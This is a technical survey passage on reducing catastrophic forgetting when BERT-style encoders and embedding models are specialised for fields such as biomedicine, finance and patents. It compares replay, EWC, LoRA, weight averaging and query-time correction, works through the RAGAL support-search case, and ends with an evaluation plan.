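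Selecting replay text by gradient size helped only a little. Arumae and colleagues' biomedical RoBERTa averaged 85.1 on five GLUE tasks and SQuAD when they sampled the replay text at random, and 85.5 when they sampled evenly across texts with small and large gradients. Computing those gradients for a million texts takes about five days on one GPU.

Developers often lack the original training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had models write their own replay text instead, which nearly eliminated forgetting. The method does not carry over directly to BERT-style encoders because, unlike the text generators in the study, they are not built to write running text. The researchers also fine-tuned a Llama model on hardware code while replaying general text from another model's corpus. Ordinary replay caused more forgetting than no replay, but penalising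 changes in the model's predictions on the same text almost eliminated forgetting. An encoder's developer could apply the same penalty to predictions for masked words.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses general text once, before specialised training begins. The developer runs a sample of it through the original encoder and calculates the gradient of the loss for every weight. The average squared gradient is the weight's Fisher value:

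$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}^{(j)}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

A large value means that small changes to the weight strongly affect predictions on general text. Specialised training then adds a penalty for moving each weight $\theta_i$ from its original value $\theta_i^*$:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

In a simple example, an encoder has two weights, both starting at 1. On two general texts, the first weight's gradients are 3 and −3 and the second's are 1 and −1, so their Fisher values are 9 and 1. The loss on the specialised text is $(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 4)^2$, which is lowest when the weights add up to 4. Without a penalty, gradient descent raises both weights equally. The table compares this with two penalties at $\lambda = 0.1$, one using a value of 5 for each weight and the other using the Fisher values.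 The estimated harm to general performance is $\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$.

| Penalty | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Remaining specialised loss | Estimated general harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Equal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 6.4 |
| Fisher-weighted | 0.18 | 1.65 | 0.03 | 3.0 |

The Fisher-weighted penalty does better on both measures because it shifts most of the change to the weight that matters less for general text. It helps less if learning the new field requires changing the same weights that general text depends on. It also treats each weight separately, so it misses cases where two changes are harmless alone but damaging together.

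The main extra computation in elastic weight consolidation is the initial gradient calculation. Training must also store each weight's original value and Fisher value, about 220 million extra numbers for the smaller BERT. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the method as a widely used baseline for models that learn from images and text together.

### Lower learning rates for lower layers

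A third method needs no general text. It gives each layer a lower learning rate than the layer above it:

$$\eta^{(l-1)} = \frac{\eta^{(l)}}{\rho}$$

Arumae and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, counting 14 layers including the input and output layers, and tried three values of $\rho$. With $\rho = 1.3$, the lowest layer learns about 30 times more slowly than the top one. With 1.7 the factor is about 1,000, and with 2.6 it is about 250,000, which almost freezes the lower half of the network.

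The method assumes that the lower layers hold knowledge useful in every field and that the encoder can specialise near the top. This fits the earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning mostly changes BERT's top layers. The method adds no computation, but the developer has to choose $\rho$. With $\rho$ set to 2.6, RoBERTa's general average was 88.28, almost the same as the original's 88.30, but the encoder learned clinical text less easily.

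### Three methods compared on RoBERTa

Arumae and colleagues tested all three methods in the RoBERTa experiment described earlier, retraining each version on the same seven general and three biomedical tasks.

| Biomedical training | General average | Biomedical average |
|---|---|---|
| None (original RoBERTa) | 88.30 | 74.69 |
| Unprotected | 84.44 | 75.74 |
| Full general and biomedical corpora together | 86.15 | 75.44 |
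| Replay | 86.04 | 77.24 |
| Layer-wise learning rates | 87.72 | 74.39 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 87.90 | 77.28 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced the drop in general performance from 3.9 points to 0.4, layer-wise learning rates reduced it to 0.6, and replay reduced it to 2.3. However, layer-wise learning rates also prevented the encoder from specialising, and it scored slightly below the original RoBERTa on biomedical tasks.

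EWC and replay both raised the biomedical average by about 1.5 points over unprotected training. If this gain is real, some of the general knowledge lost in unprotected training is also useful in biomedicine. The evidence is stronger for replay, which improved scores on all three tasks, by 0.5 points at recognising chemicals and diseases, 2.3 at finding chemical–protein relations and 1.7 on BioASQ questions. EWC's gain came almost entirely from BioASQ, where it scored 4.3 points higher, a difference of only about six questions. With Fisher values estimated from a different sample of general text, EWC's biomedical average was only 75.90.

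The bonus also disappeared when Arumae and colleagues continued training on clinical notes. Unprotected training gave the best clinical average, 84.8, compared with 84.2 for replay, 83.5 for EWC and 83.3 for layer-wise rates. But it scored only 83.0 on general tasks, where replay scored 84.5, EWC 87.0 and layer-wise rates 87.5. The three protective methods therefore scored 0.6 to 1.5 points lower than unprotected training on clinical tasks and 1.5 to 4.5 points higher on general ones.

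Another limitation is that the encoder made only one pass over the biomedical articles. Longer training could let the weights drift further, and the results do not show whether the same penalty or amount of replay would still preserve general performance.

### Inference with and without retraining

Rongali and colleagues ran a similar experiment that included natural language inference. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) for one pass over biomedical abstracts and hospital notes. Besides replay and EWC, they tested an equal penalty on all weights and gradient episodic memory (GEM). At each step, GEM compares the gradients for specialised and general text and, if they conflict, removes the part of the specialised gradient that would raise the general loss.

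The table shows their results for RoBERTa, averaged over three runs. For the first three columns, they fine-tuned the encoder on the task before testing it. For the last, they fine-tuned it on clinical pairs from MedNLI and tested it directly on the general pairs in SNLI.

| Specialised training | SNLI, retrained | SQuAD, retrained | MedNLI | SNLI, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | – |
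| Unprotected | 89.6 | 76.3 | 84.0 | 45.1 |
| Replay | 90.8 | 79.3 | 85.4 | 51.8 |
| EWC | 91.3 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 51.2 |
| Equal penalty | 91.4 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 43.3 |
| GEM | 89.9 | 76.6 | 84.4 | 42.3 |

EWC again preserved more general performance than replay after retraining, and replay again led in the specialised field. The equal penalty preserved everything because it kept the encoder from learning much, as shown by a MedNLI score below the original RoBERTa's. Rongali and colleagues did not tune the strength of the penalties, so a weaker one might have done better. But Arumae and colleagues found that removing the Fisher values from EWC greatly reduced biomedical scores.

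Replay and EWC improved direct accuracy on SNLI by six or seven points, much more than they improved retrained accuracy. The best direct score is still only 51.8, compared with about 33 for guessing among three labels. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from fine-tuning on MedNLI, which had no protection against forgetting. The benefit also varies by encoder. BERT improved from 39.6 to 41.1 with EWC but did not improve with replay.

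Small encoders seem to need a less restrictive method. On MedNLI, DistilBERT scored 76.1 without specialised training, 78.3 with unprotected training, 78.5 with replay and 76.3 with EWC. Rongali and colleagues suggest that a small network has too few spare weights to absorb new knowledge when EWC's penalty holds many of its weights in place. Marek and colleagues found a similar limit in text generators. A small model whose capacity was nearly full after training on a lot of text could not learn new material without losing old material, even with replay.

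### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the new matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins with the original encoder. In the smaller BERT, an attention matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. At rank 8 the correction has 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288, about 2% as many. This saves memory during training. The developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ afterwards, so the encoder runs at its usual speed, or can remove the correction to get the original encoder back.

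LoRA can greatly reduce forgetting, partly because the encoder learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes five runs in which BERT learned a series of tasks, including RTE, MRPC and CoLA. Accuracy on the earlier tasks later fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still had the higher final average over all tasks, at 64.5% against 59.5%, so BERT must have learned the tasks less well initially with LoRA.

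Some of LoRA's weakness may come from a poorly chosen learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on an encoder that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Over 15 runs each, full fine-tuning averaged 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. But cutting the learning rate to a quarter raised LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. With both rates tuned, LoRA would apparently have been slightly ahead.

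LoRA's low rank limits how many directions its correction to the weights can take, but not how large that correction can be, so LoRA does not guarantee that the encoder will keep its general features. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter text generator on mathematics, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with standard fine-tuning.

### Averaging the old and new weights

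Weight interpolation comes after ordinary fine-tuning. The developer takes each weight from the original encoder, $\theta_0$, and the same weight from the fine-tuned one, $\theta_1$, and calculates

$$\theta_a = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta_1$$

The result is the original encoder when $a = 0$ and the fine-tuned one when $a = 1$. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.60, $a = 0.5$ sets it to 0.40. The two encoders must have the same architecture, and one should be trained starting from the other. Averaging two unrelated networks usually fails, because weights in the same position can serve different purposes.

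In *Feature Protection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared interpolation with other ways of protecting pretrained features. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to recognise objects in the ImageNet photographs, then tested it on five other image collections, including sketches and artwork. The table shows selected settings.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of five other collections |
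|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.5 | 53.8 |
| Equal penalty on changed weights | 76.9 | 61.4 |
| Penalty on changed outputs | 82.5 | 62.2 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Interpolation, $a = 0.4$ | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| Interpolation, $a = 0.6$ | 82.4 | 61.9 |

With $a = 0.6$, the mixture did better on both measures than either of the two models it combines. The penalty on changed outputs did about as well. For each training image, it adds the squared difference between the new model's output and the original's to the loss. A text encoder could use the same penalty, but Rongali and colleagues found that a related method made specialised training take about three times as much compute.

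Tan and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the features or only the classification layer. They saved copies of the model during training and fitted a new classification layer to each, using images from the new style. Accuracy still fell as fine-tuning continued, so the features had worsened. Mai and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved the features in their image experiments, so the damage evidently depends on the model and the training.

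### Why a mixture can win in the specialised field

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* that mixtures can beat fine-tuned language models at the skill those models were fine-tuned for. They trained three text generators with 7 to 9 billion parameters to follow instructions, then had GPT-4 score their answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

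| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a penalty on large weights | Penalty, then averaging with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.68 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.57 | 6.81 | 7.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.52 | 6.59 | 6.83 |

The differences are small for an 80-question test, but averaging helped in all six comparisons, which covered two kinds of penalty on each model. Hao and colleagues call the underlying problem overadaptation, meaning that fine-tuning moves the weights too far towards the particular training examples.

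Their explanation balances two sources of error, and a model with one weight is enough to show it. Suppose the best weight for general text is 0 and the best for the specialised field is 1. The original model has 0. Fine-tuning gives 1 on average, but noise in the examples adds a random error with a variance of 0.25. The expected squared error of a mixture in the specialised field is

$$(1-a)^2 + 0.25a^2$$

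The first term is bias from the original weight, and the second is variance from the fine-tuned one. At $a = 0.8$ the error falls from the fine-tuned model's 0.25 to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, the minimum. The expected error on general text also falls, from 1.25 to 0.80. With less noise, for example from a much larger specialised corpus, the best value of $a$ moves towards 1 and averaging reduces the specialised error by less. Encoders trained on billions of specialised words may therefore benefit less from averaging than models fine-tuned on a small set of instructions.

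### Merged search models

Weight interpolation also works for embedding models. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Cocktail*, fine-tuned copies of BGE, a general BERT-sized embedding model, on nine datasets. They averaged each copy's weights with the original's at $a = 0.5$ and tested the merged models on 15 MTEB search tasks. They report detailed nDCG@10 scores for three of the datasets.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Original | Fine-tuned | Average of the two |
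|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 71.81 | 75.96 | 74.78 |
| HotpotQA | 14 other tasks | 49.81 | 47.49 | 49.98 |
| Quora | Quora | 88.90 | 90.31 | 89.93 |
| Quora | 14 other tasks | 48.59 | 47.43 | 48.09 |
| MS MARCO | MS MARCO | 41.15 | 42.23 | 42.01 |
| MS MARCO | 14 other tasks | 52.00 | 51.98 | 52.71 |

For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, averaging kept about 70% of the specialised gain and removed all of the general loss. For Quora, it kept a similar share of the gain but removed only a little over half of the loss. These datasets cover everyday subjects, so the losses were smaller than ChEmbed's seven points, and a chemistry model's general performance might be harder to restore.

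Xiao and colleagues also averaged the original model with all nine fine-tuned copies, giving more weight to copies that did better on a few examples of the target task. This raised the average score on the other 14 tasks to 50.64 when the target was HotpotQA and 49.11 when it was Quora. Some of the improvement probably comes from direct training, because the mixture includes models trained for some of those 14 tasks.

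Kebir, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Improving Ad-hoc Search Effectiveness for Conversational Information Retrieval via Model Merging*, applied the same idea to conversational search, where a query such as "When did she write it?" depends on earlier turns. They fine-tuned ANCE, an encoder trained on MS MARCO, on a set of conversations, which lowered its MS MARCO score by 14%. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the original reduced the drop to 3%. The next table gives nDCG@3 on three collections that they did not use for training or for choosing the mixture.

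| Model | Conversations (CAsT 2020) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ANCE | 18.6 | 43.5 | 31.0 |
| Conversational version | 22.7 | 32.8 | 24.9 |
| Average of the two | 24.9 | 40.5 | 29.5 |

Averaging recovered roughly three quarters of the lost general performance on both ordinary search collections. It also made conversational search on CAsT 2020 better than with either parent model, as overadaptation would predict, but barely changed the conversational score on CAsT 2019.

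Kebir and colleagues compared averaging with two alternatives on a harder set of conversations. Training on both kinds of search at once kept slightly more general performance, losing 3.7% on MS MARCO compared with 5.1% for averaging, but it required the old data and a new training run. Early stopping after 100 steps kept general performance, but the model's conversational score was about 50% lower than the averaged model's.

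The best mixture tested used a different value of $a$ at each depth, taking the lowest layers entirely from the conversational model and the highest layers 80% from the original. Layer-wise learning rates do the opposite and protect the lowest layers. A second mixture, which interpolated along an arc instead of a straight line, kept $a$ between 0.5 and 0.6 at every depth and performed about as well. The exact division between layers may therefore matter little for this model.

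Other researchers use merging to add knowledge of a field. *Effect of Model Merging in Domain-Specific Ad-hoc Retrieval* (2025) combines a search model with a model trained on a field's documents that cannot search, using separate proportions for the lower and upper layers. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes a way to add new domains to an embedding model without retraining it on all the earlier data.

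Merging does not always work. *ModernVBERT* (2025) reports merging two versions of an encoder for images of documents, one saved before contrastive training and one after. The merged model regained some of the lost ability to match images with captions, but it was worse than either version at finding documents. Developers therefore have to test a merged model on each kind of task it will serve.

### Correcting the query at search time

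TTT-EMBED, the method of Chen and Wu, leaves the specialised model's weights and the stored document embeddings unchanged. It learns a correction vector and adds it to the embedding of each query:

1. The model embeds a query as usual and finds its ten nearest documents.
2. A reranker, a slower model that reads the query and a document together, scores each of the ten for relevance.
3. An optimiser takes 300 steps to find a vector $v$ that brings the similarity scores closer to the reranker's scores, across all the queries of one task.
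4. The system adds this vector to every query in the task and searches the whole collection again.

If $x$ is the original query embedding and $n$ is the number of queries used to learn $v$, the new embedding is

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x + \alpha v}{\|x + \alpha v\|}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The factor $\alpha$ halves the correction when it comes from only one query and leaves it almost unchanged when it comes from hundreds. Dividing by the length does not affect the ranking, so the system ranks a document with embedding $z$ by

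$$x \cdot z + \alpha\, v \cdot z$$

The second term is the same for every query in the task, so each document gets a fixed bonus or penalty. Suppose document A scores 0.60 for a query and document B scores 0.62. If the correction adds 0.05 to A and subtracts 0.01 from B, A moves ahead, 0.65 to 0.61. Such a correction can offset a model's general preference for the wrong kind of document, but it cannot restore a distinction that matters for only some queries.

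TTT-EMBED raised the average score of the Qwen model specialised in finding agent skills from 45.4 to 53.4 on 15 general search tasks, above the original model's 49.9. Performance on skill queries did not change because the system applied no correction to them, so it needs a way to distinguish skill queries from general ones.

Much of the improvement comes from the reranker and is not specific to repairing forgetting. Just reordering each query's ten documents by the same reranker scores raised the specialised model to 51.6. TTT-EMBED also raised the original model by 7.1 points, to about 57.0. With TTT-EMBED applied to both models, the specialised model was 3.6 points behind, compared with 4.5 points before. By that measure, TTT-EMBED removed only about a fifth of the loss from specialisation.

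The method also takes a lot of computation to set up. Producing ten scores for each of 12,263 queries requires more than 120,000 runs of a reranker with 4 billion parameters, about seven times as many parameters as the embedding model has. The system does not have to score every query, though. In a separate test on the original Qwen model, Chen and Wu learned the corrections from 80% of the queries, and scores on the remaining 20% rose by 6.0 points. A correction learned from 14 tasks raised the score on the fifteenth by an average of 4.4 points.

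### What each method needs

| Method | Old data | Old weights | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Throughout training | As a starting point | Up to twice as much training |
| Elastic weight consolidation | A sample, once | Throughout training | One set of gradients, plus memory |
| Layer-wise learning rates | None | As a starting point | Only trial runs to choose the rates |
| LoRA | None | Throughout training | None; training needs less memory |
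| Weight interpolation | A test set to choose the mixture | After training | Only tests of the mixtures |
| TTT-EMBED | None, but it needs sample queries | None | Reranker scores and a second search |

Of these methods, only TTT-EMBED adds computation when the encoder is in use. It is also the only one that works when a company provides embeddings but keeps the model's weights private. For open encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, the original weights are easy to get but the full training data often isn't, which favours interpolation. EWC and replay can use substitute data, as when Rongali and colleagues used Wikipedia text in place of the encoders' full training corpora.

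Interpolation can also be combined with other methods, since it works on any encoder whose original weights are still available. Hao and colleagues got their best scores on all three models by penalising the weights during fine-tuning and averaging the weights afterwards.

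## When is a specialised encoder worth using, and how can a hidden loss be found?

A specialised encoder is most likely to be worth using when the task is narrow, good training examples exist, and tests on the actual texts show that strong general models are not good enough. Older specialised encoders are often worse at search in their own field than newer general ones. Finding out what specialisation has damaged requires testing each kind of text separately, because one group of users can get worse results even when the average score rises and the training loss falls.

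### General models on financial text

The first reason to specialise an encoder is that general models seem to handle specialised text less well. In *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?*, Tang and Yang (2024) built FinMTEB, a 64-dataset financial counterpart to MTEB, and tested seven general embedding models on it.

| Model | MTEB | FinMTEB | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 | 63.09 | −8.58 |
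| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 67.16 | 59.98 | −7.18 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 66.63 | 64.75 | −1.88 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.23 | 58.95 | −5.28 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 | 61.36 | −0.90 |
| instructor-base | 59.54 | 54.79 | −4.75 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 56.53 | 54.31 | −2.22 |

Financial texts have longer sentences, so they might simply be harder. To check, Tang and Yang measured each dataset's difficulty in four ways: how often a version of ChatGPT answered its questions wrongly, its reading level, how unpredictable its wording was, and how far apart grammatically linked words stood. For each measure, they sorted the datasets into low, medium and high difficulty, and the models still did worse on the financial datasets within every group. This is better evidence than the raw drop, although the financial and general datasets in a group could still contain different kinds of task.

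The size of the drop is uncertain. MTEB's headline score weights every dataset equally, while FinMTEB's appears to weight seven task types equally, so the two columns are not quite comparable. Some scores also changed in a fuller version, *FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025). bge-large-en-v1.5 scores 63.01 there, which would reduce its drop from 5.3 points to 1.2.

Tang and Yang also concluded that a model's rank on MTEB does not predict its rank on financial text. Their rank correlations for individual tasks range from −0.80 to 0.60, and none is statistically significant. But the reported p-values are consistent with a comparison of only five models, where only an almost perfect correlation would be significant. The averages in the table have a rank correlation of 0.75. General rank seems good enough for drawing up a shortlist of models for financial text, but not for choosing between the top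 few.

### Does a financial model do better?

A drop on financial text does not prove that a specialised model would avoid it. In 2025 Tang and Yang trained such a model, Fin-E5, from e5-mistral-7b-instruct. They used expert-checked financial questions, and a language model generated more tasks for people such as analysts and fund managers. The table gives scores on the English part of FinMTEB, multiplied by 100.

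| Model | Type | Search | Classification | Average of seven task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General, masked words only | 2.1 | 55.0 | 34.2 |
| FinBERT | Financial, masked words only | 11.0 | 59.2 | 42.1 |
| Word counts | No neural network | 20.8 | 47.0 | 45.0 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | General embedding model | 64.6 | 64.4 | 63.0 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | General embedding model | 67.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
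| voyage-3-large | General commercial model | 74.6 | 68.6 | 67.7 |
| Fin-E5 | Financial embedding model | 71.1 | 75.7 | 67.7 |

Fin-E5 gained 2.9 points over its starting model on FinMTEB after only 100 training steps. Most of the gain came from classification, and its scores for clustering and summarisation fell. Overall it tied with voyage-3-large, a general model that is better at search. FinBERT, which was not trained to place related texts close together, scored lower on average than a simple count of shared words. FinMTEB contains no general text, so it does not measure what Fin-E5 lost outside finance.

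An older specialised encoder can still be a good choice for classification. *JFinTEB* (Suzuki and Sakaji, 2026) makes a similar comparison in Japanese. On six classification tasks, where labelled examples are available, a Japanese FinBERT with 111 million parameters averaged 79.1, close to the 79.7 of Multilingual E5-large, a general embedding model five times its size. But on four search tasks, FinBERT averaged 40.0 and the best general model averaged 94.0.

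### Recent comparisons in patents and biomedicine

In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) tested how well 22 models could find the patents that another patent cites. A general model with 8 billion parameters did best, with an nDCG@10 of 0.197, even though the legal style of patents ought to favour a specialist. A patent model with 344 million parameters scored 0.167, the same as the general Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. PatentSBERTa, an older patent model, scored 0.140, below the 0.153 of BM25, a standard keyword search.

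Smaller models run faster, though. On the same graphics processor, the 8-billion-parameter models handled about 80 patents a second and the 0.6-billion-parameter one about 250. A company with hundreds of millions of documents might reasonably accept the smaller model's lower score.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney also fine-tuned each of four models in two ways on patents for assistive technology, such as hearing aids and wheelchairs, then tested them on a separate patent collection. Search got significantly worse in five of the eight cases, and the models that had started out strongest declined most. The models had evidently learned something narrower than patents in general.

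In *OntologyBench* (2026), a specialised encoder outperformed larger models at finding a disease from three phenotypes, meaning observable traits such as symptoms. BioLORD, a biomedical model with about 0.1 billion parameters, scored 0.151, while Qwen3-Embedding scored 0.109 with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.080 with 4 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model on this kind of task raised its score by 0.204, to about 0.313. On this task, the right training examples mattered far more than size, although fine-tuning lowered the scores of some other combinations of model and task.

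### RAGAL and the loss nobody saw

*RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes a case where ordinary testing missed the damage. RAGAL is an assistant for technical-support staff at the Romanian agency that finances rural investments. It searches 15,073 resolved support tickets, written informally, and 815 passages from formal documents such as procedures and manuals. No text could leave the agency, so all training ran on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

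RAGAL's easiest improvement came before any fine-tuning. Its score on an internal test rose from 62% to 81% when it combined embeddings with keyword search and sent different kinds of question to different parts of the collection.

Changing the embedding model did not help. RAGAL used bge-m3, a general multilingual model from 2024. Its recall@10 on the tickets was 0.663, so the right ticket was among the first ten results for 66.3% of queries. Two newer models scored lower, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B at 0.580 and the other at 0.627. On the patents in Yousefiramandi and Cooney's study, however, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B did much better than bge-m3.

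Mușetoiu therefore fine-tuned bge-m3 on 4,835 pairs, each linking a user's problem description to the subject and resolution of the same ticket. Recall@10 on 300 held-out tickets rose to 0.850. The training curves and everyday use showed no sign of a problem.

Mușetoiu found the damage only after building a second test from documents. A language model running inside the agency generated questions about each passage, and 126 of them became the test set. The fine-tuned model did worse on these than the original. Mușetoiu then trained again on the ticket pairs plus 1,962 other generated questions, a form of replay that used the agency's own documents.

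| Test | Measure | Original | Tickets only | Tickets and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Recall@10 | 0.663 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Tickets | Right result first | 0.397 | 0.600 | 0.583 |
| Tickets | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.489 | 0.684 | 0.677 |
| Documents | Recall@10 | 0.881 | 0.849 | 0.881 |
| Documents | Right result first | 0.484 | 0.421 | 0.500 |
| Documents | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.613 | 0.562 | 0.632 |

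The gain on tickets is clear, at 56 more queries out of 300. The document loss is much less certain, at 4 questions out of 126 on recall@10 and 8 on ranking the right result first. Every document measure fell, but they all come from the same 126 questions, so the drops are not independent evidence of a loss. The repair may look more effective than it is, because the same language model wrote the training and test questions, and staff would phrase theirs differently.

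### The break-even point

Whether the first fine-tuned model was an improvement overall depends on what people search for. If a share $p$ of queries concerns tickets and the rest concerns documents, average recall@10 changes by

$$0.187p - 0.032(1-p) = 0.219p - 0.032$$

This is zero when $p = 0.032/0.219$, or about 0.15, so the fine-tuned model does better on average when tickets make up more than about 15% of queries. Tickets make up 97% of the passages in RAGAL's index, but the threshold applies to queries, and we can't tell from the index how often people search for tickets.

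The threshold is 21% for mean reciprocal rank and 24% for ranking the right result first. The skill-search model that Chen and Wu tested gained 14.0 points on skills and lost 4.5 on general search, so its threshold is also 24%.

Sampling error matters more than the choice of measure. If the original and fine-tuned models disagree on about 10% of document questions, the 3.2-point loss has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The true loss could then be anywhere from zero to about 9 points, and the break-even could be as high as 32%.

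The formula also weights all failures equally. Suppose missing the right procedure does five times as much harm as missing an old ticket, because someone may then apply the wrong rule. The document term becomes 0.16, and tickets would have to make up 46% of queries before the fine-tuned model was the better choice.

### What an average can hide

If 90% of queries concern tickets, the first fine-tuned model raises average recall@10 from 0.685 to 0.850, and the average doesn't show the loss on documents. Even if document search had stopped working altogether, leaving people who search only the documents with a useless tool, the average would still have risen to 0.765.

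Averages can also hide losses within a single field. *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues, 2025) describes MedTE, a medical model trained from the general model GTE-Base on about two million pairs of medical texts. MedTE averaged 0.578 across 51 medical tasks, against 0.529 for GTE-Base, but the scores for each source of text are more mixed.

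| Source of text | GTE-Base | MedTE |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Clinical-trial records | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| PubMed | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Biology preprints (bioRxiv) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Medical preprints (medRxiv) | 0.78 | 0.74 |

MedTE improved on clinical records but got slightly worse on research papers. That trade-off might suit a hospital but probably not a medical library.

MedTE did even worse on textbooks. *CardioEmbed* (Young and Matthews, 2025) tested whether models could match sentences from cardiology textbooks with paraphrases of them. GTE-Base put the right match first for 92.3% of sentences and MedTE for 83.7%. Medical training seems to have made the model considerably worse on this kind of medical text.

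### One model or two?

A developer who wants to avoid the trade-off can keep both models, using the original for documents and the fine-tuned one for tickets. For RAGAL, this would give recall@10 of 0.881 on documents and 0.850 on tickets. The model from the second round of training matched both figures, so keeping two models would have added cost without improving recall. Two models make more sense when combined training still leaves a serious loss, or when there are no usable examples of the other kind of text.

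Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so each model needs its own index. If users already choose which collection to search, that is enough. Otherwise the system needs a router, a component that guesses which model suits each query, and its mistakes have a price. Suppose both models index everything and the router is right for a share $r$ of queries of either kind. Compared with using the ticket model for everything, average recall@10 changes by

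$$0.032\,r\,(1-p) - 0.187\,(1-r)\,p$$

With equal numbers of ticket and document queries, the router has to route more than 85% of them correctly to raise the average. If 90% of the queries are tickets, it has to route more than 98% correctly. A developer might still accept a slightly lower average to protect document users.

RAGAL's existing routing rules show how such mistakes happen. One support request was almost identical to an earlier ticket, which the embedding search ranked first or second. But the request's procedural vocabulary triggered a rule favouring documents, which moved eight passages from manuals above the ticket. The assistant didn't mention the ticket in its answer. Mușetoiu fixed this by guaranteeing the top results of the general search a place regardless of the rule.

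### Why training loss is a poor stopping rule

Early stopping based on validation loss would have ended MedTE's training too late. Khodadad and colleagues trained it for 8,000 steps, about four passes over their data, and the loss fell steadily on both the training and validation pairs. But the average benchmark score peaked around step 6,000 and was lower by step 8,000. They released the step 8,000 version.

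Ordinary overfitting would have raised the validation loss. MedTE was still improving at its training task, picking out a text's partner from a batch of 1,024 pairs from a single source. The benchmark also includes classification and clustering, which need other distinctions. This is only one training run, but the same gap can arise wherever the validation examples resemble the training examples more than the tasks the model will be used for. RAGAL's validation pairs all came from tickets, so no loss curve could have shown the damage to document search.

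It is safer to save the model at intervals and score each version on a small development set for each kind of text. The final test questions must not be used to choose a version, since that would make the result look better than it is.

### A test plan

1. Score the original encoder on every test before training starts, along with one or two strong general models and, for search, BM25. Young and Matthews describe their cardiology model's score of 0.20 on a general medical search task as a trade-off of specialisation. They list no score for the model they started from, so the training may or may not have lowered it.

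2. Build a separate test set for each kind of text and each group of users. If two models disagree on 10% of questions, detecting a three-point loss with 80% power takes nearly 900 questions, about seven times as many as RAGAL's document test had. Real queries are better than generated ones. When Mușetoiu replayed two real support requests through RAGAL, they exposed three defects that no synthetic test had caught.

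3. Add general inference and similarity tests, such as MNLI and STS-B, and general search tasks if the encoder will serve a search engine. Myntti and colleagues covered similarity and search together by running the revised English MTEB.

4. Use both evaluation protocols. For the direct one, compare cosine similarities on STS-B. For inference, train a small classifier on the original encoder's frozen embeddings and apply it unchanged to the specialised encoder's. For the retrained one, fine-tune both encoders on MNLI and STS-B with the same settings.

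5. Repeat the specialised training with at least three random seeds, and repeat the retrained evaluations too. Report the spread as well as the mean. Yousefiramandi and Cooney had enough computing time to do this for only two of their four models, so a small team may have to reserve the repeats for the version it intends to release.

6. Decide before training how large a loss is acceptable for each group, and hold back any model that exceeds it, however good its average.
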